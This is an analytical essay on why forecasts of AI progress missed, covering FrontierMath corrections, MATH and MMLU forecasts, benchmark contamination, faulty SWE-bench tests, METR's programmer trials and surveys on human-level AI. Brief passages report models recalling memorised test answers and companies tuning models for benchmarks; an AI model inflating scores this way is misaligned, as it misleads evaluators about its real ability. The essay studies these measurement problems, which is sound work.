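The log-odds line comes much closer to the actual 94%. But this example was chosen with hindsight, from a test on which scores rose unusually fast, and the problems changed along the way. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that on 12 June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 123 of the 300 problems behind these scores and removed five more. Forecasters had little reason to suspect so many errors, because Epoch AI had earlier estimated from a sample that about one problem in 20 had one.

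If no system could get credit for a faulty problem, the highest possible score on the old set would have been about 57%, and a system that scored 40.7% would have solved 71% of the sound problems. With the scores rescaled this way, the straight line reaches 100% in about five months and the log-odds line reaches 98% in nine, so both rise too fast. The assumption is extreme, since a small error in a problem does not necessarily change its answer, but the correction could account for much of the apparent jump in 2026. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro set a record of only 50% on the old set, but that could have been as much as 87% of the sound problems.

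According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI also changed the testing conditions in November 2025, letting models use ten times as much text on each problem because they kept reaching the old limit. Some of that year's gain may therefore come from the higher limit.

The faulty problems probably made the LEAP panel's forecasts look worse than they were. The panel might have forecast higher scores if it had known that the 19% record it saw could have been as high as 33% on sound problems. Todd's forecast was too low in any case, because AI had passed 32% on the old set by the end of 2025.

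The better line differs between two older tests, MATH and MMLU. The table extends the records on MATH from March 2021 to June 2022 and on MMLU from July 2020 to March 2022.

| Test and date | Straight line | Log-odds line | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH, June 2023 | 85% | 88% | 69.6% |
| MMLU, June 2023 | 85% | 81% | 86.4% |
| FrontierMath, September 2026 | 70% | 90% | 94%, on corrected problems |

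On MATH both lines were too fast, and the log-odds line was worse. On MMLU the straight line was closer.

Thinking in S-curves also led forecasters to overestimate scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests the ability to fix real software. Epoch AI found that some respondents to the AI Digest survey expected scores to climb quickly on the steep part of the curve. They forecast about 90%, where they thought the test would saturate, but the best score was 80.9%. Faulty questions probably don't explain the shortfall, since other analyses put the error rate at 5% to 10%, and different models had together solved 87% of the problems.

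### Expecting a fast trend to slow down

Linear extrapolation doesn't fully explain Todd's forecast for FrontierMath either. A straight line from 2% in late 2024 through the 19% that the LEAP panel saw in 2025 reaches roughly 50% by the end of 2026. Todd forecast 32%, so he must also have expected progress to slow.

Todd's other explanation accounts for this. AI had advanced faster since 2024, and in early 2025 he was unsure whether the faster trend would last or progress would return to its earlier pace. He often forecast a value about halfway between the two, but the faster trend continued.

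A halfway forecast is reasonable if both trends seem equally likely, even though it will be wrong whichever one continues. Todd also admits that he gave too little weight to further acceleration, which is a more serious criticism. If progress might speed up further, the faster trend isn't the upper limit, and the middle of the range is above the halfway point between the two trends.

A similar discount produced an accurate forecast in 2022. Steinhardt (2022), in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, found that records on other tests often rose more slowly after a large early jump. On one test the record went from 67% to 86% within two months, then took another four months to pass 90%. He therefore assumed that MATH scores would rise about 60% as fast as before, which gave a forecast of 71% for June 2023. The actual result was 69.6%.

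Todd and Steinhardt both expected a slowdown, which made Todd's forecast too low and Steinhardt's nearly exact. One possible reason is that a single model, Minerva, had produced almost all of the earlier rise on MATH, whereas the faster trend after 2024 came from many models. A one-off jump is a better reason to expect slower progress than a trend that several companies have kept up.

### What people find hard

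Some forecasters seem to have predicted how well AI would do on a test from how hard the test would be for a person. Epoch AI read the reasons that a few dozen AI Digest respondents gave for their forecasts on Cybench, which uses tasks from professional hacking competitions. Some respondents cited how difficult the tasks looked rather than extrapolating from earlier scores.

A related mistake may have affected forecasts about OpenAI's risk rating for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. The rating would rise if a model could help an expert develop a new kind of threat, or meaningfully help someone with only basic training. Many respondents argued that AI would struggle with the expert-level task, and Epoch AI knows of no evidence that they were wrong. But they also underestimated how much AI would help beginners, and GPT-5.2 seems to have met the second condition.

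Todd made a similar assumption about mathematics. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and coming up with new ideas. The gap is large for most people, since many excellent students never prove an important theorem.

The problems that are hard for machines may differ from those that are hard for people, partly because machines can draw on more of the literature. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a FrontierMath problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the intended work. Epoch AI notes that the mathematician who wrote the problem didn't know about the paper.

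AI systems also differ in what they do well. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee compares leading models on Epoch AI's indices of ability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below the 167 scored by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. A forecaster who correctly predicted AI's overall ability could still have got the score in either field wrong.

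Forecasters who judge tasks by how hard they are for humans should be too pessimistic about some and too optimistic about others, which fits the record quite well. The researchers surveyed in 2016 gave AI less than a 10% chance of matching the best Putnam entrants by 2031, but expected robots to fold laundry within about five years. Misreading a curve wouldn't produce that contrast. However, there is little direct evidence of how people reasoned, because most respondents gave no reasons.

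### New methods and larger budgets

A trend line can't show the effect of a method that nobody has used yet. Minerva's jump on MATH in June 2022 came from several changes, which Steinhardt listed two weeks later. Step-by-step reasoning had come into serious use with PaLM, the Google model Minerva was based on. The mathematical training text included web pages with their formulas intact, which earlier collections had often filtered out. Sampling many answers to each problem and choosing the most common one added almost 17 points, while making the model nearly nine times bigger added only seven.

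The Hypermind forecasters made their predictions in August 2021, before most of this work. They couldn't have inferred the later improvements from the earlier scores, though wider ranges would have allowed for unknown improvements.

By July 2022 the methods were public, and Steinhardt's research group spent an hour estimating how much more each could improve performance. When a smaller version of Minerva made 256 attempts at a problem, at least one was correct, with sound reasoning, at least 68% of the time. Its most common answer was right about 25 percentage points less often. A better way of choosing among the attempts could therefore raise the score a lot without a better model. The group also estimated that calculation mistakes made up about 30% of Minerva's remaining errors, and thought these would be fairly easy to fix.

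Steinhardt correctly expected most of the gain on MMLU to come from bigger models, though he wrote in *AI forecasting two years in* that he had probably underestimated it slightly. He also warned that companies may build unpublished improvements into their models.

The low forecasts of training costs in the 2022 persuasion tournament may have had a similar effect. If so, the forecasters who predicted the lowest costs should also have predicted the lowest test scores, but nobody seems to have published that comparison.

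Overlooked methods can't explain every underestimate. In March 2025 Todd named four sources of progress:

- more initial training on text
- reinforcement learning
- more computing while a model works on an answer
- software that lets models act as agents

He correctly identified all four and expected them to keep working through 2028, which they have so far, but his forecasts were still too low.

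### Effort, prizes and input limits

Hypermind's small prizes and input limits don't explain why its forecasts for MATH were too low, since the result also surprised the Samotsvety group, which was better paid and had no such limits.

Steinhardt came to think that effort makes forecasts more accurate, because experts did better in formal forecasts than in casual remarks. He added in *AI forecasting two years in* that selection may explain part of the difference, since people who choose to record a forecast may already know more.

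Careless forecasts of a record score will tend to be too low, because someone who gives the question two minutes may pick a number near the current record, which can only rise. A participant in Hypermind's contest commented that the website displayed the current values, and suspected that this led poorly informed forecasters to guess too low. A reader asked whether the 2023 average still contained forecasts that people had entered a year earlier and never updated. If it did, that might help explain why Hypermind's forecasters underestimated MMLU a second time.

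Forecasters can also misread a question. The AI Digest survey asked for annualised revenue, and anyone who instead forecast total revenue for 2025 would have given a lower number. Epoch AI checked the 33 written explanations and found that nine clearly referred to annualised revenue, two clearly referred to the full year, and 22 were vague. Misreading was probably not the main reason respondents expected only about half the actual revenue.

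### Which scores the laboratories would publish

People who forecast published scores also have to guess what companies will publish. Many AI Digest respondents thought a high score on Cybench would suggest that a model could carry out serious cyberattacks, and they expected laboratories to avoid publishing such scores because of the scrutiny they would attract. Epoch AI guesses that this expectation and the failure to extrapolate from earlier scores were the two main reasons for the underestimate.

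These two reasons together can explain only about ten points of the 20-point error, since the other half came from an outdated starting record. Epoch AI suspects that the same reasoning slightly lowered forecasts of OpenAI's weapons rating. But that reasoning should also have lowered the forecasts for cybersecurity and autonomy, and the median respondent thought both ratings would probably rise.

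More often, publication habits should make forecasts too high, because published results can only understate what AI can do. In 2023, for example, Steinhardt noted that several known techniques would probably have raised the MMLU score, but nobody had formally reported results with them. A forecaster who correctly predicted what the best methods could achieve would then have overestimated the highest published score.

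### Simple rules and human judgement

If people extrapolate badly, a mechanical rule might do better. The Forecasting Research Institute tried two such rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend, and individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat either.

This result has little to do with AI. Only four of the 38 questions concerned AI's performance on tests, and the institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule that predicts no change will usually be right about nuclear attacks, but it would have left the MATH record at about 50% from autumn 2022 onwards, which was far too low.

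Combining forecasts helped more than individual skill did. The tournament's median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants' forecasts. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat trend extrapolation.

Judgement and straight-line extrapolation were each more accurate on one of the two AI tests with forecasts for June 2023. For MATH, Steinhardt's median forecast of 73% was much closer to the result than the extrapolated 85%. For MMLU, his forecast of 82% was slightly less accurate than the extrapolation, and Hypermind's 72.5% was far less accurate.

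General caution doesn't explain the errors either, since the tournament's forecasters overestimated climate technology. AI Digest's respondents also expected public opinion to change more than it did. They forecast that 2% of Americans would name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did.

Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the people with the best records on AI gained their advantage by trusting "log-linear graphs" even when the conclusions sounded like science fiction. On these graphs, each step up the scale multiplies a quantity by the same amount, so steady exponential growth looks like a straight line. They suit quantities with no fixed ceiling, such as the computing power used in training. Log-odds are a better scale for test scores, which have a maximum.

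Nardo's main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. It correctly predicted that chatbots would write notes to themselves and later act as agents. It also predicted a surge in AI propaganda and an internet divided along ideological lines, which didn't happen to the extent he expected. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo helped write, wrongly predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026. These examples suggest that extending trends works better for technology than for politics. However, Nardo picked the forecasters after they had succeeded, and people who trusted similar graphs and were wrong would be less well known.

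### Whether forecasters have corrected

Some forecasters adjusted quickly. Steinhardt underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU in 2021, but his forecasts for both a year later were close to the results. He listed his past underestimates as a reason to aim higher. He then raised his median for MATH from 71% to 73% because the Metaculus crowd expected more, and this moved it slightly further from the result.

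Metaculus forecasters may have overcorrected elsewhere. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that in August 2023 they gave a 25% chance that the best MATH score of 2024 would exceed the 95th percentile of the superforecasters' forecasts in the persuasion tournament. They gave a 50% chance that the best MMLU score would exceed the equivalent threshold. Later figures from the Forecasting Research Institute imply that neither score exceeded its threshold, although both came close.

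AI Digest's volunteers also did well, and their benchmark forecasts for 2025 were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. But the LEAP panel was much too low on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro later that year, so not all forecasters had learned from the earlier underestimates. Most of the panel's members had not taken part in the earlier contests, so they had no misses of their own to learn from.

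Todd says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. This is his own assessment, and some of those forecasts are not yet due. AI Digest has also run a survey for 2026. Its results will be a fairer test of whether people who follow AI closely still underestimate its progress, because all the forecasts share a deadline and the questions were set before the outcomes were known.

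## Tests of whether a high benchmark score means real capability

Most of the underestimates since 2021 concern test scores. Forecasters expected 12.7% on MATH and the result was 50.3%, but this shows that they underestimated AI's mathematical ability only if the test measures that ability. A score can be too high because the questions were in the model's training data or because its developers trained it for that test, and too low because some questions are faulty. Even an accurate score can mislead if the test covers only the part of a skill that a computer can mark.

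### Leaked questions and practice for the test

Language models learn from internet text that includes the questions and answers of well-known tests, so a model may recall an answer it couldn't have worked out. Researchers call this contamination, and the most direct check is to write new questions in the style of the old ones and see whether scores fall.

In 2024, researchers at the training-data company Scale AI checked whether models had memorised GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems that need a few steps of arithmetic. They had people write 1,205 new problems of matching difficulty, without help from language models. The worst-affected models scored about eight percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading companies' models did almost as well as before. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact wording of the old questions tended to drop further,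 which suggests that they had partly memorised them.

GSM8K is much easier than MATH, so this doesn't settle how much of the MATH record came from memory. But eight points of inflation would explain only about a fifth of the 37.6 points by which Hypermind's forecasters underestimated the MATH score.

The data in a test can also give away the answer. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. It looked accurate in validation tests but did poorly in hospitals.

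Training a model on thousands of questions similar to those in a test is harder to detect than training it on the real ones. According to Epoch AI, many AI companies tune their models for SWE-bench Verified, and some people have the job of raising the score. Such tuning does no harm if the skill carries over to other software, but a higher score on the same benchmark can't show that it does.

### Correct code that fails and passing code that nobody wants

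SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real Python software projects. A model reads a description of a bug or missing feature and changes the code. It solves the problem if the changed code passes hidden tests that programmers wrote to go with the original fix.

In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped to create the benchmark, published an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not reliably solve. Experienced engineers reviewed them and found that at least 59.4% had tests that would reject correct work, for example by looking for a function name that the description never mentioned. As a share of the whole benchmark, that is at least

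0.594 × 138 / 500 ≈ 16%

which is well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had cited a month or so earlier.

Faults like these make AI look less capable than it is. If no model could pass a faulty problem, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the 2025 record of 80.9% was already close to that. Yet models had together solved 87% of the problems, so some models must have passed faulty ones. They may have guessed the missing detail or remembered the original fix. OpenAI found that the leading models it tested could reproduce some of the fixes from memory, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

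AI Digest's respondents had forecast 88% on this test, which was too high. But faulty tests held the actual score down, and remembered answers may have pushed it up, so the miss is little evidence of whether they overestimated AI's programming ability.

Even code that passes fair tests may not be good enough to use. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, asked four maintainers (the programmers who decide what goes into a project) to review 296 AI-written changes to three of the projects in the benchmark. In March 2026 it reported that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the automatic tests. They also rejected about a third of the human fixes that the projects had adopted, but METR's estimate allows for this.

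On that estimate, a model with a score of 80% would have solved about 40% of the problems to a maintainer's satisfaction. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI, because the models in METR's study got one attempt, while a human contributor can reply to a maintainer's comments and try again. The newest models in the study dated from late 2025.

### METR's trials with programmers

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to test whether AI saves programmers time, which maintainers' judgements of AI's code don't reveal. Sixteen experienced contributors to large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read) listed 246 tasks that they needed to do anyway, most of which would take an hour or two. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI tools.

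Before they started, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Experts in economics and machine learning had also expected AI to cut the time, by close to 40%.

METR (2025) thought "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" was a much more robust lesson from the trial than the one people quickly took as proven, that AI slows programmers down. The programmers in the trial knew their projects well and worked to high standards, so AI probably had less to add and its work needed more checking.

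The trial found an overestimate of AI in the same months in which several forecasts of test scores turned out accurate or too low. It also shows that programmers' own reports can be wrong about whether AI helps or hinders them, as well as by how much.

METR began a larger study in August 2025, with 57 programmers, 143 projects and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives these results:

| Programmers | Change in time when they could use AI | Confidence interval |
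| --- | --- | --- |
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same people in the later study | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later figures suggest a speed-up, but both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, particularly as METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it.

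Suppose a programmer has eight tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and two that each take 20 hours without it and two hours with it. AI cuts the total by 64%, from 56 hours to 20. If the programmer keeps the two long tasks out of the study to avoid doing them by hand, the measured saving is zero. One participant described avoiding this kind of task. METR therefore thinks its estimate of the saving is probably a lower bound.

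*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for the missing programmers and tasks. It estimates a speed-up of about 20%, compared with about 6% in the data as a whole, but it deliberately uses assumptions that favour a large effect.

Other evidence, such as surveys, has its own weaknesses. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while estimates of the gain in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had judged such gains in 2025.

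METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the problem of missing tasks by giving everyone the same one. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model, and METR randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is good evidence that the newer model was more useful to people, at least for a task with an easily measured result. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot can't show how much AI helps overall.

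In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), Chen and Stratton studied 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. AI raised coding productivity, but the output of finished software grew by less. After firms adopted AI agents, reviewing code took longer, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

### Results that nobody could have memorised

The best evidence that high scores reflect ability comes from problems that were new when AI solved them. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets new problems each year, so the models that reached gold-medal standard in July 2025 could not have learned the answers in advance. Unsolved problems such as Navier–Stokes are a stricter test, because there is no known answer that could have leaked into the training data.

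Epoch AI's *AI in math* describes a benchmark built on this principle. It consists of 68 significant problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Mathematicians are also using AI in their own work. In August 2026, 25% of new mathematics papers on the main preprint website acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April. 6% of the August papers credited it with a substantial research contribution. Some of the rise may come from changing customs about what to acknowledge, but mathematicians have little reason to give AI substantial credit for results they found themselves.

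The growth in AI companies' revenue also suggests that high scores reflect real capability, since customers are unlikely to pay many times more each year for models that only do well on tests. Epoch AI considers revenue a counterexample to the idea that models quickly become more impressive but are slow to become more useful.

AI companies' own research provides some evidence too. OpenAI estimates how often AI agents complete tasks from its researchers without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The researchers wanted this work done, so nobody could have trained a model on the answers. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over.

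METR has also examined how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's main estimate, which is that AI's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to three times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration.

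Outsiders can't check this estimate properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The remaining evidence includes a faster rise on Epoch AI's index of ability, but that index combines benchmark scores, so it can't show that high benchmark scores mean real capability.

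### Checkable and open-ended tasks

It takes little time or judgement to check an Olympiad answer, a Lean proof or code that comes with tests. AI companies use such tasks in reinforcement learning, which needs a score for every attempt. Tasks such as choosing a research direction are much harder to score, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they object to forecasts that treat success on checkable tasks as a sign that AI will soon automate AI research. In their first tests, AI agents carried out open-ended research and wrote papers about it, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

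Several other results from late 2026 fit this view. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two models at the top of its index. METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step forward on checkable tasks but probably could not fully automate AI research. Inside OpenAI, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. How easily the work can be checked can't fully explain that gap, since programmers can test such code.

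Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure in hours the gap between benchmark performance and real work. METR rates models by the length of task they can complete with a given chance of success, measured by how long the task takes a human. Naam estimated from benchmark scores that the best models of September 2026 could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success. For real work at OpenAI, his estimate was about 12 minutes, or 133 times shorter. When he compared the same models on both measures, the gap was a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

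Some of the tasks that people give AI are impossible or badly described, which makes its success rate at work look too low. OpenAI's figures allow a rough correction. They show success falling by 11 percentage points from tasks of two to four hours to tasks twice as long. If one task in ten were impossible, a model that completed 80% of the possible tasks would have an overall success rate of 72%. Tasks with that overall rate would be about 1.7 times as long as tasks with an overall rate of 80%. This would shrink Naam's 33-fold gap to about 20-fold, which is still very large.

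The best reply to Kapoor and colleagues is that AI is also improving on open-ended tasks, from a lower starting point. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on freelance jobs such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to The Decoder, the index has 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, from 358 freelancers, and people judge whether AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best system succeeded on 2.5% of the projects when the test came out. Fable 5 later reached 15.8%.

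Whether the gap between benchmark scores and real work is growing depends partly on the scale. In about a year, the best FrontierMath score rose by 38.7 percentage points. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on freelance jobs, rose by only 13.3 points in about eight months. In log-odds, which allow for slow progress near the bottom of a test, the freelance score rose by 1.99, from −3.66 to −1.67. FrontierMath gained 3.51 over its year, or about 2.3 per eight months. On this scale, AI improved at the freelance jobs about 85% as fast as on FrontierMath, which was chosen for its unusually rapid rise. However, better software around the models caused some of the freelance gain, and a freelance job with a clear brief is still much less open-ended than research.

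There is less evidence about research itself. METR's update of November 2026, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, added tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations AI designed for them useful, and that AI was worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Kapoor and colleagues are right about the present gap, at least in research, but the claim that it is growing has much weaker support.

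### Which underestimates hold up

| Result that beat forecasts or expectations | Main doubt about the score | Did people underestimate ability? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Go, 2016 | None, since AlphaGo played new games against a top player | Yes |
| Winograd schemas, 2019 and 2020 | Clues in the wording and practice questions | Partly |
| MATH, 2022 | Old questions, available to the public | Yes, as later contests confirmed |
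| MMLU, 2022 and 2023 | Multiple-choice exams test only part of a profession | Yes for knowledge, unclear for work |
| Olympiad gold, 2025 | None, since the problems were new | Yes |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, late 2025 | Only 15 problems | Unclear |
| Length of software tasks, 2026 | Few long tasks, and all easy to check | Probably, for that kind of task |
| FrontierMath, 2026 | Epoch AI corrected many faulty problems | Yes, but by less than the scores imply |
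| Navier–Stokes, 2026 | None | Yes |

The evidence that high scores reflect real capability is strongest in mathematics. In 2021, Hypermind's forecasters expected a score of 52% on MATH by June 2025. In July 2025, AI solved five of the six Olympiad problems, which no model had seen and which are harder than almost anything in MATH. Even if leaked questions inflated MATH scores, the forecasters had still underestimated AI's mathematical ability.

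The evidence on programming is more mixed. Experts who expected AI to save experienced programmers close to 40% of their time in early 2025 were too optimistic, even though AI was already beating most people's expectations on tests. Programmers probably work faster with AI now, but nobody has measured the gain well enough to tell whether today's forecasts are too high or too low.

Cotra's forecast for 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell a real surprise from a noisy score. In January she predicted that by the end of the year, the best model would have a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The record was then about five hours. Within weeks METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026) concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast was much too conservative. But METR had too few long tasks to test the model properly, so the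 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 hours, barely above the old record, to 66 hours.

Measuring AI progress by how long tasks take people can also mislead. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, so a model could appear to make more than tenfold progress in that range with only a small improvement. Above 30 minutes, difficulty for AI rose fairly steadily with task length. The LEAP panel's forecast of a three-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, which AI reached in April, lies in this more reliable range, so the panel probably did underestimate how fast AI would improve at checkable software tasks.

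## Comparing forecasts of single tasks with forecasts of human-level AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that the LEAP panel made in April and May 2026. The median expert gave even odds that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours. The experts' median year for AGI, something close to human-level AI, was 2050. The software forecast already looks years too late, since Naam estimated 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. How much earlier the AGI date should be, if at all, depends on how closely the two events are connected.

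### Defining and observing human-level AI

Anyone can check whether an AI system scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam paper, but it is much harder to tell whether HLMI has been achieved. Survey respondents are told to ignore any part of a task in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, so each respondent has to decide whether that covers the work of priests, nannies or therapists.

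Even people who work with the same survey describe HLMI differently. Half of AI Digest's respondents expected it by 2030. Epoch AI took HLMI to mean machines that can do every task, apparently including physical ones, while the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes it as AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. On the narrower reading, that forecast could be right even if no robot can fold laundry in 2030.

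Some forecasting projects avoid the vagueness by relying on someone's opinion. The LEAP question depends on whether more than half the panel agrees that AGI exists, and a question in the 2022 persuasion tournament depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says so. Forecasters then have to predict the judges' opinions as well as the technology, as they do with LEAP's question about rapid progress.

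So far, only the earliest dates in any HLMI forecast have passed. The 2016 panel gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2025. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the four groups of experts gave it a 10% chance by dates between 2020 and 2024. HLMI didn't arrive by those dates, but events given a 10% chance usually don't happen, so this is almost no evidence about the later dates.

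### Waiting for the slowest skill

One success by one system is enough for a milestone. HLMI requires machines to have every skill that human work involves, so it can't arrive before the slowest one. Suppose there are ten such skills, and each has an independent 50% chance of arriving by 2040. The chance that all ten have arrived by then is

0.5^10 ≈ 0.1%

For an even chance of having all ten, each skill would need a 93% chance.

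AI may master some skills earlier than forecast without mastering the last one any sooner. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to master nine skills in 2035 and a tenth, such as nursing frail patients, in 2060. Because HLMI requires all ten, the forecaster expects it in 2060. If AI mastered the first nine in 2027, the forecaster would have greatly underestimated progress on each of them, but the forecast for HLMI could still be right.

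But this assumes that the forecaster knows which skill will be last. Suppose instead that all ten skills have the same constant chance of arriving in any year, with a median of ten years each. The median for all ten to arrive is then 39 years, because any of them could be the slowest. If nine arrive within five years, the last one has an even chance of arriving in the ten years after that, so the median for all ten falls from 39 years to 15.

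The researchers surveyed in 2023 were wrong about which skills AI would be slow to acquire. Of the 39 tasks, they expected solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, to take the longest, at 27 years. They expected robots to be able to install the wiring in a new house ten years sooner. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, within three years, when robots still had difficulty doing laundry.

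Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last for machines to take over. The most common answers were in computing and mathematics (91 people), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). These answers may still turn out to be right, since proving theorems is only part of a mathematician's job, but they suggest that many respondents expected difficult intellectual work to delay full automation. After AI's results in mathematics, forecasters who based their dates on that expectation have good reason to move them earlier, though there is much less reason to do so for those who based their dates on the slow progress of robot hands.

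### Skills that arrive together

The figure of 0.1% also depends on the skills being independent. In reality they share causes, including better chips, better training methods and the money that companies spend on both. Suppose there is an even chance of some general advance in AI by 2040. If it happens, each skill has a 90% chance of arriving by then, and if it doesn't, each has a 10% chance. Any single skill still has a 50% chance, but the chance of all ten is now

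0.5 × 0.9^10 + 0.5 × 0.1^10 ≈ 17%

Early arrivals are also evidence about the remaining skills. Once nine skills have arrived, a forecaster can be almost certain that the general advance has happened, so the tenth skill's chance rises from 50% to 90%. If the skills were independent, the chance would stay at 50%.

There is good evidence that progress on different computer tasks has common causes. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld are strongly correlated with scores on the three other benchmarks in the AI Digest survey, perhaps because all five reflect one underlying ability. ChatGPT's completion of several survey tasks at once fits this explanation too. The evidence is much weaker for physical work. Robots fell behind the 2016 forecasts during the same years that language models beat them, so whatever was improving the language models did not help robots nearly as much.

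This could change if AI takes over AI research. Systems that did the work of robotics engineers might speed up progress on the slowest skills. Success at programming and mathematics would then matter for every other skill, including folding laundry. The size of the effect depends on how much those systems can do without slow physical experiments and whether they can do the open-ended parts of research, where AI is still much weaker.

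### How the HLMI dates moved

The AI Impacts surveys show how researchers' forecasts for HLMI and for single tasks changed over the same period. All the dates below combine answers from people who gave years and people who gave probabilities.

| Survey | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
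| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

Full automation of labour means that for any occupation, machines could do the job better and more cheaply than people.

Between 2016 and 2022, forecasts for most tasks moved later, while the HLMI date moved one year earlier and the full-automation date 28 years later. Between 2022 and 2023, the average task date moved one year earlier, HLMI 13 years earlier and full automation 48 years earlier. Among respondents who gave years, Grace and colleagues found the 2023 shifts in HLMI and full automation statistically significant (p = 0.0001 and p = 0.0052). The 2023 survey also covered four more conferences and journals, but researchers who published in them gave similar answers to the rest.

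The 13-year change in the HLMI forecast is closer to the change in the task forecasts when each is measured as a share of the time remaining. Respondents put HLMI 37 years away in 2022 and 24 years away in 2023, a cut of about a third. The average time remaining for a task fell by about two years, which would also be a cut of a third for a task previously expected in six years. Respondents may have shortened all their forecasts by about a third. This comparison is rough because the expected time remaining varied a lot between tasks.

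AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports that those who answered the survey in 2024 expect advanced AI "sooner than we thought". This suggests that forecasts moved earlier again, but it gives no new date for HLMI.

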